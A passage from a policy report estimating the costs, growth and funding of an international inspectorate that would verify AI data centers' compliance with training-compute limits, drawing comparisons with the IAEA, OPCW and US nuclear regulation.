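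The operator could instead ship the sampled servers to a neutral laboratory. It could remove the disks first, and the chips' working memory empties when the power goes off. An eight-chip server that was away for two weeks would lose about 2,700 chip-hours, worth $7,900 with H100s or $25,600 with B200s. Shipping and insurance might add $3,000. Sending only the sampled chip would cut the lost computing to an eighth, if the other seven could keep working.

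Fear of sabotage could make inspections much more expensive. An operator might refuse to reconnect a server to a sensitive network if it feared that somebody at the laboratory had tampered with the server. Replacing all 12 servers from each visit, at about $270,000 each, would cost about $3.2 million per visit, minus whatever the operator could get for the old ones. Letting the operator's staff watch the laboratory work would be cheaper, though they would need to travel.

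### When the host pays more than the inspectors

The 300-site plan has 600 visits a year, with 12 servers opened on each visit. It would cost the inspectorate €60 million to €160 million, and hosts would spend another $27 million to $49 million on staff time. The next table gives the value of lost computing, assuming that every site has 100,000 chips working on one job. Many sites run smaller jobs or serve users, so the table's figures for deliberate pauses are upper estimates.

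| How the 12 servers are checked | Lost computing per year, H100s | Lost computing per year, B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors connect a device while the server runs | About 0 | About 0 |
| Technicians remove all 12 after a failure has stopped the job | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Operator pauses the job once per visit | $30 million | $95 million |
| Operator ships all 12 to a laboratory for two weeks | $57 million | $184 million |
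| Operator pauses the job separately for each server | $354 million | $1.1 billion |

The inspectorate would pay more than the operators under either of the top two methods. Pausing once per visit would make the two sides' costs similar, at $57 million to $144 million for the operators. Pausing for each server would cost the operators several times the inspectorate's whole budget, but no competent operator would agree to it.

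An agreement that uses laboratories to save the inspectorate money would mostly move the cost to the operators. At the earlier rate of 1,200 chips a year per inspector, about six inspectors could examine one chip from each of the 7,200 servers. The operators would lose $57 million to $184 million in computing and pay about $22 million more for shipping. The inspectorate would still need to make some visits to look for undeclared chips.

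With resident inspectors, the inspectorate and the operator would split the cost almost evenly. Two residents at a site would cost the inspectorate about €660,000 a year. If each needs an escort for an eight-hour shift every day, the operator would pay about $584,000 a year at $100 an hour. The operator would not have to stop a training job unless the residents asked to open a server.

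## How does the cost grow as data centers multiply, and who would pay?

If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and an agreement holds its training limit at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors will need to check about 16 times as many chips in three years. The number of checks would stay flat if the limit rose as fast as capacity, but would grow more than 400-fold if the limit were lowered to keep up with better algorithms. Travel, equipment and headquarters work would probably grow more slowly. Even a bill 16 times larger would be small compared with what companies spend on AI data centers. But international inspectorates depend on states for money, and the states that would owe the most have sometimes paid late.

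### Which costs grow with the number of chips

The computing power of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power soon grows at the same rate, which fits its 2.6-fold rise over the past year.

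Three years of 2.5-fold growth multiply capacity by 15.6. At a fixed training limit, the number of random checks would grow just as fast.

The list of declared chips would grow more slowly than total computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying them doubled every 13 months. If the price of a chip stayed the same, the number of chips grew about 1.9-fold a year, or almost sevenfold in three years. At that rate, the number of chips leaving the list each day, which might be 20,000 now, would reach about 140,000 in three years.

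Equipment costs grow with the number of racks and halls. If the imaginary site with 100,000 H100s used racks of 72 chips, it would need about 2,800 seals instead of 6,250, saving roughly €170,000 of the €1.26 million equipment bill.

Headquarters work grows partly with the number of states. The IAEA's 2026 budget for analyzing declarations, satellite images and other information works out to about €75,000 for each of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. At that rate, twenty more states with AI data centers would add perhaps €1.5 million a year. Visits to 200 more sites would add €40 million to €107 million at the rates of the 300-site plan. But a single distrusted state can cost far more than the average, as Iran does.

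| Work | Grows with | Growth over three years on current trends |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, if the training limit is fixed | Computing capacity | 16-fold |
| Keeping the chip list | Physical chips | About 7-fold |
| Seals and cameras | Racks and halls | Up to 7-fold, less if racks hold more chips |
| Travel, briefings and floor-plan checks | Sites and buildings | Anywhere from almost none to 16-fold |
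| Evaluating countries | States | Little |

### Three years of checks under different limits

The next table shows how the yearly number of checks would change under three policies. It starts from 37 million H100-equivalents and the 283,000 checks a year needed to catch a 10^25 run with 90 percent probability.

| Late in | H100-equivalents running | Limit stays at 10^25 FLOP | Limit rises 2.5-fold a year | Limit falls threefold a year |
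|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37 million | 283,000 | 283,000 | 283,000 |
| 2027 | 93 million | 710,000 | 283,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2028 | 231 million | 1.8 million | 283,000 | 16 million |
| 2029 | 578 million | 4.4 million | 283,000 | 119 million |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks a year per inspector, the fixed limit would require 283 inspectors now and about 4,400 in late 2029. Inspectors who open servers in the field would make only 300 checks a year, so the limit would require almost 15,000 of them in late 2029.

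A rising limit would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2029 and need no more checks than today. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise that threshold to 10^26. The Act allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which would be a 64-fold increase in three years. A limit that rose 2.5-fold a year would therefore still affect more training runs every year.

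### Why better algorithms push the limit down

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. An agreement meant to prevent the training of models that capable would have to lower its limit on training computation at the same pace.

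The smaller run would need only about 140 H100s for a month, or 18 servers. Finding one such run among 578 million H100-equivalents would take 119 million checks a year. Sampling would no longer make sense, and an agreement that strict would have to restrict what chips can do or where they are.

Keeping the number of checks flat has the opposite drawback. By late 2029, a developer could use the permitted 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, four times the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training now. Even the fixed limit would by then allow the equivalent of a 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP run with today's methods.

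Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the limit falls, because more companies and states become able to break it. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They think controls on known chips would keep working, since inspectors would monitor each chip individually and could, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole facility.

Baker is more optimistic about cost, arguing that once the world had 2.5 billion chips, the world economy would have to grow to pay for more. Baker calculates that even if chip spending then rose to a fifth of world output with no economic growth, the number of checks relative to output would rise at most eightfold.

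The two positions are compatible because Baker holds the size of the violation fixed. Catching 10,000 chips that break the rules for a year takes 8,500 checks today and would take about 133,000 in three years, still fewer than the 165,000 items that Baker thinks the IAEA examines annually. If the violation also shrank to a third of its size each year, inspectors would need 3.6 million checks by then. Baker's argument about the economy gives little reassurance about the next few years, because at 2.5-fold annual growth the world would not reach 2.5 billion H100-equivalents until mid-2031. Until then, the number of checks could grow much faster than world output.

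### What could slow the growth in work

**Larger campuses.** In August 2024 the largest AI data center had a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, and Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months. At that rate it would grow 35-fold in three years, more than twice the growth in total capacity. If typical sites grew that fast, the world would need fewer of them than it has now.

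Typical sites probably grow more slowly. Epoch AI listed 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's capacity in mid-September 2026, and 99 sites with 46 percent in early December. Total capacity probably grew by about a fifth in between, which would make the average listed site roughly a tenth larger. This is weak evidence, since some of the added sites are older ones that Epoch had only just found.

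Inspecting a large campus in one visit saves a lot of time. If a campus had eight buildings, each the size of the imaginary 100,000-chip site, eight separate visits by four inspectors would take 160 inspector-days. On a single visit, the team would travel once, attend the briefings once and open the same number of servers as at one site, because the sample size depends on the share of dummies. Only the floor-plan checks and the watch on the loading docks would grow eightfold. The team would spend ten working days on site, and the visit would take 56 inspector-days including travel and a weekend, about a third as many as separate visits. Cameras would have to cover the docks that nobody was watching.

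States could reduce the number of sites by agreeing to make owners move their chips into facilities of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. There could then be at most about 370 sites today, or 5,800 if the stock grew to 578 million H100-equivalents. To stay at 370 sites with that larger stock, the average site would have to be slightly larger than Colossus 2 is now.

Koopmanschap and Barten list several remote methods that would lower monitoring costs, including proofs of what a developer trained and licenses that a chip's built-in software checks without an inspector present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a simpler method as usable now, in which software analyzes the chip-hours, power and network use that cloud companies already record for billing. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but no one has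 systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

Rapid growth would help new security features spread. If every chip sold from a certain date had a secure log, those chips would make up 94 percent of the world's capacity three years later. But inspectors would still have to check the older chips by hand. If every new chip had a secure log starting now, the older chips would total 37 million H100-equivalents and need 283,000 checks a year at a 10^25 limit. Each year of delay would multiply both numbers by 2.5.

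A shortage of money may limit the growth of data centers before a shortage of inspectors does. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew as fast as the cost of leading supercomputers, it would reach almost $7 trillion in three years, nearly 6 percent of today's world output. Epoch estimated in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. A later Epoch study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, so the slowdown may not come soon. If capacity only doubled each year, the number of checks at a fixed limit would rise eightfold in three years instead of 16-fold.

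### How the IAEA copes with more to inspect

Nuclear inspectors may also face a building boom. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025), a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, examines what that would mean for the IAEA. Thirty-one states have pledged to work toward tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. The IAEA's high projection is a 2.5-fold increase by then, whereas AI computing capacity now grows that much in a year.

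Findlay gives no forecast of the cost and says the IAEA cannot produce one either, because too much depends on the design and location of the new reactors. Small modular reactors, which factories would build in series, might need fewer inspector hours because they hold less fuel. But some designs have fuel that moves through the reactor, and others would run unattended in remote places or on barges, so inspectors would need new methods for many of them.

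Much of the current reactor construction is in states with nuclear weapons, where the IAEA has few duties, so it adds little to the agency's workload. Findlay counts 190 reactors in India and in states without nuclear weapons, with 27 more under construction and roughly 64 planned or proposed. An AI inspectorate would have to cover the United States and China, where most of the growth in data centers is taking place.

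Nuclear construction is also slow enough to give inspectors time to prepare. Two reactors in the US state of Georgia were seven years late. But the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI.

Findlay's main recommendation for new reactors, "safeguards by design", could work for data centers too. Designers would plan for inspections before construction starts, for instance by limiting the number of exits, choosing places for sealed cameras and giving inspectors their own power meters. At current growth rates, 84 percent of the capacity that exists in two years will be new, so rules for new halls would soon affect most of the world's chips.

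Closing data centers would reduce the inspection workload only slowly. More than 200 nuclear facilities had shut down permanently by March 2023, but the IAEA keeps inspecting a closed reactor until its fuel is gone, and then tracks the used fuel. Inspectors would likewise have to keep track of a closed data center's chips until somebody destroyed them.

For years, member states have kept the IAEA's regular budget at "zero real growth", so it rises only with inflation. But between 2019 and 2023, the regular safeguards budget grew 12.5 percent while prices in the euro area rose 17.6 percent, which cut its purchasing power by about 4 percent. The IAEA has responded by freezing posts, borrowing experts whom governments pay, and asking donors for equipment. Twenty-three states and the European Union run programs that supply staff, research and instruments. Findlay concludes that the agency cannot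 absorb a significant expansion of nuclear energy without more resources.

A flat budget would weaken an AI inspectorate much faster, and the decline would not show in the number of inspections. If the inspectorate could afford only 283,000 checks a year and the limit stayed at 10^25 FLOP, its chance of catching a forbidden run would fall from 90 percent to 60 percent after one year, 31 percent after two and 14 percent after three.

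### The bill beside spending on AI

In 2023, the IAEA had about €690,000 for each inspector in its core group, including the cost of all supporting staff and resources. The table applies that figure to the checks needed in late 2029, again assuming 1,000 checks per inspector.

| Training limit in late 2029 | Inspectors | Yearly cost | Share of today's AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP (rising) | 283 | €195 million | 0.02% |
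| 10^25 FLOP (fixed) | 4,400 | €3 billion | 0.3% |
| 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP (falling) | 119,000 | €82 billion | 8% |

The 300-site plan would cost €60 million to €160 million a year, an even smaller share of AI spending at 0.006 to 0.016 percent. If spending keeps growing, the shares in the table will fall. At $7 trillion a year, the €3 billion for the fixed limit would be about 0.04 percent of AI spending. Slower inspections in the field would more than triple the costs in the table, which exclude operators' own losses.

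These figures exceed what states usually pay for inspection. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimated that one enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The 300-site plan and the rising limit fall within that range, but the fixed limit would cost six times its upper end by late 2029. Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle, because governments that lead in AI have little reason to let an international body control it.

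### Who would pay

Compulsory dues from member states pay for most of the IAEA's and the OPCW's inspections. Dues give an agency income that is predictable in theory, and inspectors do not depend on the goodwill of individual donors or companies. But the whole membership has to agree on the total. At the IAEA, developing countries have long insisted that any increase for safeguards come with a roughly proportionate increase in technical aid, so states that want €10 million more for inspections may have to pay for more technical aid too.

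Curl suggests basing each state's dues on how much it takes part in the activity. The International Maritime Organization, for example, bases its dues on the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet. If AI dues were based on where computing capacity is located, the United States would pay about 72 percent and China 10 percent. At the upper estimate for the 300-site plan, that is about €115 million and €16 million a year.

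Charging the United States 72 percent of the cost would be fair, because the visits would take place mainly there, but it would leave the agency dangerously dependent on one government. The IAEA ran short of cash around the start of 2024, largely because the United States and China had not paid their dues, according to Findlay. The United States owed a much smaller share than 72 percent both then and during this year's shortfall at the OPCW. If the United States paid its AI dues late, the inspectorate would have little more than a quarter of its income.

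Curl recommends a cap, which would reduce the risk but shift the cost to states with few AI data centers. With a 25 percent cap on any one member, other countries would pay three quarters of the bill for inspections that mostly happen in the United States. They might accept this if they think dangerous AI would threaten them too.

Penalties for late payment can help with smaller states. The United Nations suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, for example. The same threat would probably have less effect on a country that hosts most of the sites and could end the agreement by leaving. A cash reserve equal to one year's spending would protect the inspectors better, at a one-time cost of €60 million to €160 million for the 300-site plan.

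**Voluntary gifts** let governments give extra money quickly, without waiting for every other member to agree. Voluntary contributions to the whole IAEA rose from €242 million in 2022 to €280 million in 2023. But donors can stop giving or attach conditions. More than three quarters of the World Health Organization's budget comes from gifts, and some observers thought that fear of losing China's contributions delayed the WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency. Curl therefore argues that an AI organization should be able to do its core work even if every donor withdrew.

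The IAEA mostly follows this principle for its inspections, since it may not use gifts to pay for its core staff posts. But its regular budget for 2025 did not cover some safeguards work, including €10.3 million for instruments and €3.2 million for training. Gifts to an AI inspectorate would be more dangerous if they came from the AI companies it inspects.

**Fees on operators.** American nuclear regulation is an example of a fee system. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, to recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. According to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), fees will cover about $819 million of its $971.5 million budget.

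The commission charges companies $337 an hour for work on a particular plant, such as an inspection or a license review, and recovers most of its remaining costs through annual fees. Each of the 95 operating reactors owes $5.55 million a year, or $5.88 million including a charge for used fuel. If 300 data centers each paid as much as a reactor, they would raise about $1.8 billion a year, 11 times the upper estimate for the 300-site plan. If the sites split that estimate equally, each would owe about €533,000.

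A regulator funded by fees is still subject to politics. Congress has capped the annual fee for reactors, and a 2026 rule adds fixed caps on charges for some reviews. Fees do not protect staffing levels either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* requested 129 fewer full-time positions than the year before, a 4.4 percent cut achieved largely through resignations, while the total budget rose. The hourly fee went up because fewer staff hours had to cover the commission's overhead.

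An international agency cannot tax American or Chinese companies directly. Each government would have to collect the fees under its own law and pass them on, and could still withhold them in a dispute. But with fees, governments would find it harder to blame late payment on a tight national budget. The fees would also be fairly simple to collect, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

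A levy on new chips would fit the workload better than a fee per site. The world added about 23 million H100-equivalents in the past year, so a charge of €7 on each, about 0.02 percent of an H100's release price, would have raised €160 million. Because chip sales grow about as fast as the stock, the levy would bring in 16 times as much after three years, without a vote on a new budget. Revenue would therefore keep up with the number of checks if the training limit stayed fixed, but not if it fell. A fee per site would also give operators a reason to stay just below the size at which inspections begin, whereas a levy paid at the factory would apply to every chip wherever it went.

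Whoever is inspected could be charged for the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states that possess chemical weapons to pay for verifying their destruction, unless the member states' Executive Council decides otherwise. Findlay mentions a milder version for nuclear reactors, a "Newcomers Fund" to which states planning their first nuclear plants, and the companies that build them, could contribute before inspections begin. A similar fund for AI could pay for the initial count at each new data center.

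Under this arrangement, a host could delay an inspection by delaying payment. The risk is greater if the host also chooses the inspector, as the six American companies may do when they hire auditors under the White House accord. Having hosts pay into a common pool and the agency assign the teams would avoid both problems. Curl estimates that charging about 45 AI companies $200,000 each for an audit would raise roughly $10 million a year, which would cover between 6 and 17 percent of the cost of the 300-site plan. Fees at that level would therefore only supplement dues.

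### Could an agency hire enough inspectors?

The 300-site plan needs 230 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA has, and a new agency could probably recruit them within a few years. The fixed limit would be much harder to staff because it would require about 4,100 additional inspectors by late 2029, while the IAEA has built a core group of only about 275 since it was founded in 1957.

Training would slow the agency down even if it had plenty of applicants. If a new inspector needed a year of training and the workload grew 2.5-fold annually, the agency would have to employ three trainees for every two working inspectors. Cutting the training to six months would reduce this to slightly more than one trainee for every two. Experienced inspectors would have to teach much of the training, which would leave them less time for visits.

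Only the inspectors who judge job logs would need AI expertise, but the agency would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. If a tenth of the 230 inspectors cost €500,000 a year instead of €150,000, the plan would cost about €8 million more a year, an increase of 5 to 13 percent. The agency could therefore afford higher pay for a few specialists, though member states might object if those specialists earned several times as much as their colleagues.

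Governments could lend some of these specialists, as they do at the IAEA. Findlay reports that the IAEA section designing new inspection methods has had trouble filling its regular posts because of the budget, and depends on experts whom member states pay. National AI institutes are an obvious source. In 2024, Curl put the British institute's budget at £100 million, but the American one's at only $10 million. Borrowed staff still answer to the government that lent them, which could be a problem if that government is in a dispute with another.

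Many people with the right experience for inspections come from the United States or China, the two countries inspectors would visit most. China would have little confidence in an American team's report on a Texas site, and the United States would probably refuse to let a Chinese engineer into that site. Both countries would more easily accept teams from third countries, but this would leave fewer candidates, and each host could still reject individuals.

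Security checks would take more time. Each host would want to know whether an inspector had worked for a rival company or an intelligence service, and the agency would need to do its own vetting rather than rely on a member state's. It might also have to bar inspectors from joining an AI company for a year or two after they left. Many specialists would turn down a job with that condition unless the agency paid them for the waiting period.

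Long careers also create retirement costs that are easy to miss in a yearly budget. According to Findlay, health insurance for retired staff makes up half of the IAEA's total liabilities, and the agency has set no money aside to pay them. An agency that hired thousands of inspectors in three years would have to budget for their retirement from the start, or use short contracts and train replacements more often.

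Starting early with a small system would ease the shortage of inspectors. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections, for example, began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. If an AI agency started with the 40 inspectors of the 100-site plan, and every inspector, including new ones, trained two more each year, it would have 1,080 after three years, assuming nobody left. That would be enough for the 300-site plan, but only a quarter of the number needed to enforce a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP.
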